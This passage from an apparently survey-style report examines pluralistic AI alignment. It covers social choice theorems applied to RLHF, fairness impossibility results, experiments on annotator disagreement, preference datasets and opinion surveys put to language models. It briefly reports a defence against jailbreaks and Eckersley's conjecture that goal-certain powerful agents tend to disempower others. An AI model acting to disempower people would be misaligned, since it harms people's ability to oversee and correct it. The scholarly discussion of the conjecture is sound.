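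They then used the ranges to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25.1 per cent of cases. One of the new models did so in 32.1 per cent, but the figure fell to 13.4 per cent when they judged each reply by nearly the lowest score in its range. Accuracy on helpfulness was two points below the ordinary model's.

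That caution makes sense when the disagreement is about harm, but less so for contested opinions, because it penalises any reply that a few people strongly dislike. The ranges also don't show who disagreed, so a developer would still need annotator-level data to find out.

The Borda theorem itself was old. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. They write that Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Ford in 1957 rediscovered it independently, and that Anderson and co-authors stated the theorem in nearly its current form in a social-choice journal in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit a similar result to a 2014 machine-learning paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal, but don't mention Anderson in their review of related work. Someone who knew the 2009 theorem would learn little from the 2023 version except that it applies to RLHF, but the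 analysis of hidden context and the distributional method would still be new to them.

### Arrow, Sen and the choice of a voting rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow proved its best-known theorem, which concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. He required a rule to respect unanimous preferences and to rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two. He showed that with three or more options, the only rules that do both are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

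The Borda count fails the second condition. If we remove C from the example, A beats B by three votes to two, so B's victory depended on C, a reply that nobody ranked first.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies this theorem to RLHF, along with one by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that a rule can't always both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide some private matter. Mishra illustrates Sen's theorem with two raters and three outputs about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). His rankings for the raters, 3–1–2 and 2–3–1, don't produce a conflict, because output 2 satisfies all the conditions. If the second rater's ranking is 1–2–3 instead, every output is ruled out. Letting the first rater decide between 1 and 3 rules out 1, letting the second decide between 2 and 3 rules out 3, and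 both prefer 1 to 2, which rules out 2.

Mishra concludes that aligning an AI system with everyone through RLHF is impossible, and recommends that companies disclose their voting rules and build models for narrower groups. The disclosure proposal is sensible, but the impossibility claim is too broad. Arrow's theorem covers only voting rules that ignore how strongly people feel. It shows that every such rule has some defect, but many people would accept the Borda count's defect.

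In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues take the more useful view that the theorem leaves developers with a choice of rules, each with known drawbacks. In their example, 23 voters produce the ranking C–B–A under the Borda count, A–B–C under instant-runoff voting and B–C–A under ranked pairs. They argue that developers should choose such a rule deliberately, and should also decide whom to ask for feedback and in what form. Their paper, which came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, describes the fields it draws on as "so far mostly disjoint communities", and they hope that using existing theory will prevent "reinventing the wheel".

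Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig mapped social choice onto RLHF in a 2024 workshop paper. Fleisig also works on annotator disagreement in NLP, so her work connects three literatures. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Dai and Fleisig warned against simply transferring voting theorems to RLHF, because it differs from an election. For example, the model keeps changing while people judge it.

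### Theorems about reward models, 2024 to 2026

Unlike an election, a reward model must also score replies nobody has judged. It scores features of the text, so changing one reply's score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such model, in which the score is a weighted sum of features. It proves that the standard training method, and a wide family of similar ones, can rank one reply above another even though every rater prefers the second. This can happen because the model has to use one set of weights for all comparisons, and a good fit to the rest can outweigh a unanimous verdict on one pair. Every standard voting rule avoids this failure, and so does a new rule the paper introduces. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the negative result to richer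 reward models.

Duplicates cause another problem. In the five-person example, everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly clumsy paraphrase of B. Adding C turned B's loss to A into a win. Language models often produce paraphrases, so a reward model may score an answer higher partly because the sample contained many versions of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that standard reward learning has this weakness. They also describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, though someone must still decide what counts as close.

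Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, even when each person's preferences are consistent. No set of scores can represent a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and co-authors, since published in the *Annals of Statistics*, that cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That result must depend on how varied the annotators' preferences are, because annotators who all agree never produce a cycle.

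One way to handle circular majority preferences is a maximal lottery, which gives each reply a probability such that people would not, on balance, prefer any other lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in voting theory and Peter Fishburn developed it. According to Halpern and colleagues, others rediscovered it independently, including machine-learning researchers who called it the "von Neumann winner". Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a recent alternative to RLHF, aims for the same solution. However, maximal lotteries don't generally protect minorities. In the five-person example, A beats both rivals, so the lottery always picks A.

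In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average satisfaction can be lost when a developer sees which replies people prefer but not how strongly they prefer them. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction a method delivers. It depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the reply they like more. When β is large, people nearly always choose that reply, so their choices reveal almost nothing about how much they prefer it. NLHF's distortion is then about β/2, the lowest possible with one comparison per person. RLHF's is at least about β, and it is exponentially worse than NLHF's when the model has to stay close to its earlier behaviour.

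*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended the optimal guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. It combined distortion with multigroup learning, which looks for one predictor that does as well for each group as that group's own best predictor. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. The method relies on giving different groups different replies, and it needs to know each user's groups. It would help with a chatbot's tone or coffee recommendations, but not with moderation, because a moderator has to make the same decision about the disputed comment for everyone.

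Collecting slightly more data may be an easier improvement. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report two studies in which two comparisons per person were enough, under mild conditions, to recover the distribution of different types of people. The developer has to know which two answers came from the same person, so these theorems give a mathematical reason to keep annotator-level data, as perspectivists had already recommended on other grounds.

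### When the conflict is between values

Even one person's judgments can conflict in this way. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) took its theorems from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Making a small, very happy population a little happier, while adding many people whose lives are just worth living, doesn't seem to make things worse. Sharing welfare equally then seems at least as good again. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are all barely worth living, which most people consider worse than the starting point. Each judgment is plausible, but together they rank the outcomes in a circle. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems with this structure.

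Eckersley thought Arrow's theorem was less troubling for AI than the ethical theorems, because a machine might be able to compare how much different people gain or lose. With the ethical theorems, there may be no satisfactory trade-off. He proposed that an AI system making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about its objective, and proved how uncertain it must be. If n judgments form a circle, the system must be uncertain about at least two of them, because accepting all but one would settle the last. If the system uses probabilities, at least one judgment must have at least a 1/n chance of being violated, which is 25 per cent for a circle of four. The system reaches this minimum by dividing its confidence equally among n orderings, each of which breaks a different judgment, much like n voters whose majority preferences run in a circle.

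He also conjectured that powerful agents with open-ended goals, and no uncertainty about those goals, will almost always try to disempower others. His paper links population ethics to safety research and mentions the fairness theorems of Kleinberg and Chouldechova as a related development.

Value pluralists also object that voting rules assume each person can rank the options, a problem that better voting rules don't solve. *The Specification Trap* argues that if Berlin was right that some values have no common measure, any single utility function must weight them arbitrarily, switch inconsistently between orderings, or leave some out. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives a practical version of this worry. When a developer adds up weighted scores for helpfulness, legality and safety, a high enough helpfulness score can cancel out a severe legal or safety violation.

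The data can't reveal the problem either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that raters generally have to choose one of two replies, even when they find the two incomparable. Adding a "can't compare" button might not help much because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues, people may be unable to tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. A company could apply the test from Raz's example of the lawyer and the clarinettist by slightly improving one reply and checking whether raters now prefer it. That would identify the indifferent raters, but someone who is merely unsure may hesitate as much as someone torn between two values.

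The usual reply is right that a system must still act and that refusing to answer is also an action, but a system can choose an answer without scoring every answer on a single scale. Eckersley lists other ways to proceed, such as asking a person, choosing at random or looking for an option that is clearly better. The argument is stronger for a chatbot that faces the same dilemma a million times, because any policy then determines how often each value is overridden. A pluralist can accept that somebody has to set this rate and still deny that it measures what the values are worth.

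### The fairness theorems

Fairness researchers proved their own impossibility results during a dispute about COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these claims could both be true. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect prediction that is equally reliable for both must have different error rates for each.

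In a hypothetical case, 50 of 100 defendants in one group and 20 of 100 in another will reoffend. In each group, the program labels 80 per cent of future reoffenders high risk, and 80 per cent of the people it labels high risk reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 10 | 4 |
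| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group 1 is four times as likely to get it. Chouldechova's general formula is FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the share who reoffend, and PPV is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. With the other figures as above, the false positive rates would be about 21 per cent for black defendants and 13 per cent for white defendants.

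Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. They wanted scores to be accurate within each group, so that 30 per cent of people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and everyone else to have the same average score, x. Accuracy means that a group's scores add up to its number of reoffenders. In the example above, this gives 50x + 50y = 50 and 80x + 20y = 20. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all three conditions can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

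Researchers disagree about how much the impossibility theorem matters in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that practitioners can usually do well on several fairness measures at once despite the theorem. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which nearly satisfying all the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates across groups. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how much inequality people will tolerate. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that researchers should reform the mathematical approach to fairness that creates this problem.

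### The same discovery or an analogy?

The fairness theorems resemble Arrow's in showing that reasonable conditions are incompatible. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) calls its own results "reminiscent of Arrow's impossibility theorem". The resemblance doesn't go much further. Arrow's theorem is about people who rank options differently, and there need not be a correct answer. The fairness theorems involve no rankings, and they do have a correct answer, which is whether the person reoffends.

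The two conflicts also disappear under different conditions, so neither theorem can be derived from the other just by changing the vocabulary. Perfect prediction removes the fairness conflict, but Arrow's remains even when everyone's ranking is known perfectly. Arrow's conflict disappears when there are only two options, because majority rule then meets all of his conditions, while the fairness conflict occurs even with only two labels.

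Some papers link the traditions. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023), the political scientists Patty and Penn found statistical fairness "theoretically disconnected" from fairness based on people's welfare, then worked out conditions under which particular versions of the two coincide. For example, equal error rates can correspond to nobody envying another group's treatment. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) applies Arrow's theorem to machine learning and calls its main result a "reincarnation" of the theorem.

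Both cases judged below to be rediscoveries involved results from voting theory, and in neither case was the result first found in NLP, fairness or safety. Mathematicians had also been losing track of the Borda result for decades before RLHF existed, so the distance between the three communities can't be the main explanation for these rediscoveries. Kleinberg and Chouldechova worked at the same time and cite each other, so their overlap is a simultaneous discovery within one field.

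| Earlier work | Later work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and co-authors on Borda scores (2009) | Siththaranjan and colleagues' Borda theorem | Rediscovery, with credit to a different forerunner |
| Maximal lotteries in voting theory | The "von Neumann winner" in machine learning | Rediscovery |
| NLP research on annotator disagreement | Hidden context, where it concerns raters' identities | Borrowing, since the paper cites annotation research from 2023 |
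| Arrow's and Sen's theorems | Mishra on RLHF | Borrowing |
| Voting axioms | Ge and colleagues on reward models | Borrowing, with new theorems |
| Arrhenius on population ethics | Eckersley on uncertain objectives | Borrowing, with new theorems |
| Berlin on incommensurable values | *The Specification Trap* | Borrowing |
| Arrow's theorem | Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova on fairness | Analogy |

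## Experiments with annotators who disagree

Theorems about voting rules take people's judgments as given. Only experiments can show whether the company would get the same split if it asked ten other people, and whether anyone could have predicted who would dissent. If the three raters who found the comment offensive were guessing, using a single label would lose nothing worth keeping. NLP researchers began to test this in the 2010s, several years before the question came up for chatbots.

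Aroyo and Welty based their 2015 case on the theory that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and most closely related to agreement. The experiments don't depend on so strong a claim, because a sentence about gadolinium can have a correct reading and still be so badly written that careful readers disagree about it. In practice, few datasets could show such disagreement. According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which developed their approach, either too few people judged each example to cover the range of opinion, or the datasets' builders combined the answers with a rule, such as majority voting, that enforces consensus.

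### One peak or two

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) avoided both problems by asking 50 people about each of 500 pairs of sentences. The raters assumed that the first sentence was true and moved a slider to show how likely this made the second. They disagreed even on this seemingly logical task, for example about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

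If such disagreement is only noise, the answers should form one cluster around the true value, with more spread for harder pairs. If annotators understand the sentences in two different ways, the answers should form two clusters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both patterns to an average of 29 answers per pair and checked which better predicted ten answers they had held back. A second cluster that arose by chance would have made the predictions worse. They found a substantial second cluster for 20 per cent of the pairs, while most pairs needed only one, and extra clusters rarely hurt the predictions. A majority vote would therefore have summarised most of this dataset fairly, but it would have been misleading for about a fifth of the pairs.

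They had first removed 14 people whose answers hardly correlated with anyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable answers. That could have removed some real dissent along with careless answers, but including these people didn't change the overall result.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether raters disagreed because they were imagining different contexts. In a separate experiment, people judged single words, then whole sentences, then a sentence with a full paragraph of context. The variance of their answers rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring, which could explain the wider spread, but tiredness should scatter answers rather than gather them into two groups. The advantage of allowing extra clusters also grew between words and sentences, then levelled off. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this part exploratory, but it is some evidence against the idea that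 a little more context would make everyone agree.

Their last experiment matters most for reward models. It tested whether the probabilities a classifier gives to the possible answers reflect how people disagree. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, on the usual single labels and compared its probabilities with the human answers. By their measure the gap was 0.37, whereas random sampling alone would produce about 0.03. BERT sometimes gave one answer a high probability when people disagreed, and spread its probability across several answers when people agreed.

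### Mistakes and unclear instructions

Some disagreement is certainly error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the text, the task or the annotator, and separates systematic from random variation. It cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues, which found that annotators contradicted themselves about 25 per cent of the time across four NLP tasks. Two people with the same views who were that inconsistent would disagree with each other just as often. In the toxicity data used for *Jury Learning*, pairs of annotators disagree 35.9 per cent of the time. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much apparent disagreement can be explained without any difference of opinion.

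Researchers can look for careless work in several ways without punishing dissent. Fleisig and colleagues describe control items, examples so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree about them. An annotator who gets these wrong probably isn't paying attention, but one who gets them right deserves more credit when she dissents on a disputed comment. Researchers can also check how long an annotator takes, or whether her answers to closely related questions are consistent. Asking her the same question again weeks later measures inconsistency directly but costs more.

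Another test is whether a model can predict an annotator's dissent on comments outside its training data. Random clicking is unpredictable, so success is good evidence that the dissent follows a pattern, but not that it reflects a reasonable opinion. If one of the three dissenters thought "offensive" meant "contains a rude word", her answers would be systematic, and a model would learn to predict them even though they came from a misunderstanding.

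Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the company wanted. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues distinguished descriptive annotation, which asks people what they think, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply somebody else's rule. A rater who ignores a company's written policy on slurs has made an error, but if the company asked for opinions, the same answer is data. Many datasets don't make clear which kind of answer annotators were asked to give. The wording of the question also matters. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. Xu and Jurgens find that models seldom represent such effects of the task or the text, and mostly attribute disagreement to the annotators.

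### A model with one output per annotator

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani et al., 2021) tested whether a classifier improves if it learns from each annotator's labels separately. The main dataset had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. For each post, at least three of the 18 annotators had judged whether it was hate speech.

1. BERT turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, which all the annotators share.
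2. Each annotator has a small output layer of her own, which turns these numbers into a prediction of her label.
3. During training, only the labels that exist count. If three people judged a post, the model learns from its errors about those three. The corrections also change the shared part, so the predictions for the other 15 people benefit.
4. For a new post, the model predicts all 18 labels and takes a majority vote.

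The votes are still aggregated, but at the end, where a developer can inspect them or replace the aggregation rule. The variance of the votes also measures how contested a post is, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.25 for an even split. If the model had ten outputs and they split seven to three on our comment, the variance would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The table compares this model with an ordinary one trained on majority labels, and with 18 separate models. Precision is the share of flagged posts that most annotators had labeled hate speech. Recall is the share of all posts with that majority label that the model flagged. F1 combines the two.

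| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| 18 separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| One shared model, 18 outputs | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model took barely longer to train than the ordinary model and scored about two points higher. It raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the hate speech, so a moderator who most wants to avoid missing abuse might prefer the ordinary model. Results were mixed on a second dataset, which covered emotions in Reddit posts. The shared model scored higher on two of six emotions, or four of six when Davani and colleagues kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, and the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

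The measure of contestedness was more successful. It tracked real disagreement among annotators better than standard estimates of a model's uncertainty did, on hate speech and on nearly all the emotions. The average variance was 0.049 when the model matched the majority and 0.170 when it didn't, so a company could use it to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

Later papers report larger improvements, which need careful reading. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained models on the full split of opinion, such as 70–30, instead of the winning label. On the Gab posts, BERT trained this way scored 71.0 on an F1 averaged over both classes, against 47.8 for BERT trained on majority labels. But a program that called every test post harmless would also score exactly 47.8. The majority-label model had failed to learn the task, whereas Davani and colleagues'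 majority-label model found more than two-thirds of the hate speech in the same collection. Muscato and colleagues' models came closer to the human split in every comparison, as expected, since they were trained to match it. With one of the two base models, majority labels gave the better F1 on abusive language, where annotators disagreed least.

*Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) explains that majority labels are hard to beat because annotators broadly agree on most examples in these datasets. A model that ignores individual annotators has an easier task on those examples.

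### Choosing a jury

*Dealing with Disagreements* left open who should get a vote. *Jury Learning*, published four months later, has the developer decide. The developer describes the twelve people who should be on a jury, for example six women and six men, or four people from the group a comment is about. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how toxic each would find the comment on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages their scores. It repeats this with 100 juries that fit the description and reports the median result, so that a few unusual jurors can't decide the outcome.

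She can vary the jury's seats by topic and search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. For our comment, the search might show that two more seats for people insulted by the word would be enough, but she would still have to decide whether they should have those seats.

The dataset contained 107,620 social media comments, each judged by five of 17,280 annotators. The system had to predict scores for comments that no annotator had seen, so Gordon and colleagues combined a language model with methods from recommender systems, which predict how someone will rate a film from their earlier ratings. A standard model, which gives everyone the same prediction, had an average error of 0.90 in predicting one person's score, compared with 0.61 for the full system. The standard model's error was much higher for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83). The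 full system nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62 respectively.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar platforms to design juries, 16 of which were usable. Compared with the pool behind the standard model, which was 74 per cent White, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-White members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members. On average, the juries changed 13.6 per cent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The changed decisions were mostly on divisive comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the rest.

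Choosing different people doesn't explain all of the 13.6 per cent. Even a jury that matched the original pool would have disagreed on some comments with the standard classifier used for comparison, and Gordon and colleagues don't report how often. The figure also doesn't measure whether the new decisions were better, since the work's premise is that no neutral answer exists to check them against. A jury seat for a rare group may be filled from very few real people. The researchers had to drop about 4 per cent of the requested jurors because too few people in the dataset fitted the description.

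### One preference per comparison

Meanwhile, laboratories were building preference data in the older way. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each to save money. When several people judged the same sample of comparisons, they agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Each comparison Anthropic released from this work includes the chosen and rejected replies but does not identify who chose.

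The laboratories had therefore noticed the disagreement. The InstructGPT paper, published in March 2022, even suggested that following the average rater might be wrong, and that when a text affects a minority group, its members' preferences might deserve more weight. OpenAI's researchers raised this idea in a discussion of limitations and didn't test it. *Jury Learning* had proposed a working method for weighting preferences this way a month earlier.

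A reward model's scores can reflect a seven-to-three split among annotators only if the split is in the data, and a majority vote removes it. If only one person labels each comparison, the model can learn about the disagreement only from similar comparisons.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Michael Zhang, Yejin Choi and colleagues used the individual judgments behind two preference datasets to examine why people disagreed and to test reward models on the contested comparisons. Most disagreements came from vague requests or different tastes in style, such as how long a reply should be, rather than mistakes. Standard reward models couldn't distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow majority. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found much the same weakness in a language classifier five years earlier.

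### DICES, PRISM and Community Alignment

From 2023, three large datasets recorded who gave each judgment about a chatbot.

| Dataset | Year | People | Countries | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 2023 | 173 in one part, 123 in the other | United States and India | The safety of 990 and 350 conversations |
| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 | 75 countries of birth | Replies in 8,011 conversations with 21 models |
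| Community Alignment | 2025 | More than 3,000 | Five | Almost 200,000 comparisons of replies |

DICES follows directly from the work on medical sentences, and Lora Aroyo led both. In the smaller part, all 123 people rated all 350 conversations, and in the larger part each conversation has 60 to 70 ratings. With this many judgments, a researcher can see whether a dissenting group is large and consistent. In exchange, the dataset covers a narrow range of material and has raters from only two countries.

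PRISM has the opposite strengths. Participants wrote their own messages to the models and scored the replies from 1 to 100, in a study led by Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford. They also filled in a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. Because people chose their own topics, few judged the same text. If someone in Kenya and someone in Chile give different scores, they may have different values or just have asked different questions. The team came largely from NLP. Kirk, Röttger and three other members had reviewed research on feedback and subjective preferences for an NLP conference in 2023.

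Of the three datasets, Community Alignment has the closest ties to alignment research. It came from a group at Meta that included Lily Hong Zhang and Smitha Milli. Milli had earlier worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a co-author of the hidden-context paper, on how AI systems should interpret the rewards their designers give them. Community Alignment used PRISM as one of its points of comparison. It gave each prompt in a shared set to at least ten people, so it can reveal disagreements of the kind DICES records.

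The Meta group also found that adding raters won't reveal their disagreements if the replies they compare are too similar. In a study of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, preferences varied far more than the replies of 21 leading models did. Suppose both drafts about our comment recommend leaving it up, but one is a little more polite. All ten people could choose the polite one, even if some wanted the comment removed, and the developer would see perfect agreement. The group therefore prompted models to produce replies that reflected different values, and showed that methods for learning varied preferences worked better on such replies.

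### Individuals and demographic groups

All three datasets record demographic details, but the experiments suggest that group membership explains the smaller part of the disagreement. When Gordon and colleagues removed the annotators' identities from their system and left only facts such as race, gender, politics and age, the average error was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the standard model. Including the identities reduced the error by another 0.20.

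In 2023, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues added layers for demographic groups to Davani and colleagues' model and found no significant improvement, according to *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025). *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Orlikowski and others found something similar, with gains often coming from what a model learns about particular annotators rather than from patterns their group shares.

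Ren and colleagues ran their own test on 35,108 tweets, which 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral themes such as care, loyalty and purity. A standard model predicted individual labels with an average F1 of 62.6. Adding three numbers per annotator, for how readily they used each label, raised this to 66.8, and a fuller description of each annotator raised it to 72.8. So about two-fifths of the gain came from accounting for the fact that some people see moral content much more often than others. The improvement was largest for purity and authority, where annotators agreed relatively little. Some of the improvement may have come from using the annotator's identity to infer a tweet's topic, because different clusters of annotators worked on different tweets.

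A real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to individuals. Suppose our ten raters are six men and four women, and the three who object are one man and two women. Half of the women object, compared with a sixth of the men. Guessing "not offensive" for everybody is right seven times out of ten. Knowing each rater's gender doesn't improve on that, because "not offensive" is still the best guess for the men, and either guess is right for half of the women.

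This affects steerable models, which Sorensen and colleagues defined as models that answer from a given point of view. A developer who tells a chatbot to answer "as a woman" will at best get an answer typical of women, and half of the women in the example would reject it. Inferring an individual's opinion from her group's average is called the ecological fallacy. *Jury Learning* partly avoids this fallacy by using groups to choose jurors and each juror's own history to predict her vote.

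Attitudes are often more useful than demographic details for steering models. Fleisig and colleagues report that people's use of social media, and whether they consider toxic content a problem, greatly help predict their judgments of hate speech. Race also helped in that study, but gender and education didn't. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Companies still need demographic details to recruit annotators, because hiring only similar people wouldn't show them how others would have answered.

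Personal history also helps, but only modestly. Henderson and colleagues predicted individual commenters' verdicts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Their best method gave the model five of the commenter's earlier comments that resembled the new case, and its predictions were right 71.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "not at fault" would do almost as well, because about 70 per cent of the forum's verdicts are "not at fault". The F1 score, which is not inflated by such guessing, rose from 58.1 with five random comments to 62.6 with five similar ones.

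### People whom the models predict badly

In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used 46 English datasets to test 15 algorithms that model individual annotators. They found that predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others, the people these models are supposed to include. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5 per cent of its maximum possible value, which is an increase of 0.4 if ratings run from 0 to 4. The result held when they left out any one family of algorithms.

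One explanation is that these models fill gaps in their information about a person with information about everyone else, which works badly for someone unusual. But careless annotators also disagree with others, and no model could predict their answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the original datasets' quality control to remove bad work, so their result may reflect both causes. Asking annotators the same questions twice would help to separate the two. A dissenter who answers consistently ought to be predictable, so if a model still predicts her answers wrongly, the errors are due to the model.

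They had also expected worse predictions for people who had labelled less, but found no significant effect. They suggest that people who care about privacy may therefore lose little by withholding data. That doesn't follow directly, because the study compared different people and didn't test what happens when some of one person's data is removed.

Their advice to dataset builders is more questionable. They recommend that builders who want high performance develop guidelines that increase agreement, since models do better where annotators agree. A guideline could tell all ten raters to accept the disputed word whenever the writer belongs to the group it describes. The raters would then agree and the model would score well, but only because whoever wrote the guideline had settled the question for them.

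### Borrowed, with a delay

The record as of December 2026 shows that alignment research mostly borrowed this result rather than rediscovering it. Durmus and colleagues, Siththaranjan and colleagues, and Sorensen and colleagues all cited annotation research between June 2023 and February 2024. DICES had the same lead author as the 2015 article, and NLP researchers built much of PRISM and wrote much of *Diverging Preferences*. These researchers themselves carried the idea into work on chatbots.

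The InstructGPT paper's remark about minority groups comes closest to an independent discovery, but it was an untested suggestion, and this report's definition requires a result. A wider search of the many papers on reward models might find a real rediscovery. The better-known works show a delay of eight years between Aroyo and Welty's article and DICES. For six of those years, researchers were already training models on human comparisons.

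Since then, NLP research on annotator disagreement has also drawn on alignment research. Muscato and colleagues use Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a pluralistic system. Lowmanstone and colleagues cite both Gabriel and the roadmap, describe perspectivist algorithms as a form of "steerable pluralistic models", and list alignment researchers first among their intended readers.

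## Survey questions put to language models

Annotation researchers collect people's judgments to train a model. Other researchers take questions that thousands of people have already answered in an opinion survey, put them to a trained model and compare the answers. This method is cheap because someone else has already paid for the survey, and it gives a numerical measure of whose views the model's answers resemble. By 2025, researchers using versions of the method had reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether models have stable values.

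### From missing words to global polls

In March 2022, Arora and colleagues tested mBERT, XLM and XLM-R on survey questions. These models predict missing words, so each question had to be rewritten as a sentence with a blank. A question about time for personal or home life became a statement that such time is "[blank]", and the score was the log-probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". The test used 24 questions from Geert Hofstede's survey, which began with IBM employees, and 238 from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, trust, migration and politics. Arora and colleagues translated the questions into 13 languages, mostly by machine, and used each language to represent one country, such as Greek for Greece.

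Three models ranked 13 countries on 17 value scales, and none of the 51 correlations between their rankings and the surveys' rankings was statistically significant. If the models had absorbed each country's values from text in its language, the countries where people score high on religious values, for example, should also have received high scores from the models. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. But chance alone would be expected to produce two or three significant results in 51 tests. The models' rankings also differed from one another. On Hofstede's "masculinity" scale, the rankings from mBERT and XLM had a correlation of −0.41, although both models had learned from Wikipedia.

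A year later, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, could give models multiple-choice questions as people see them. They put 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they read off the probability a model gave to each answer letter and compared this distribution with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65.

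All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any of the models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The untuned models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while those OpenAI had trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer.

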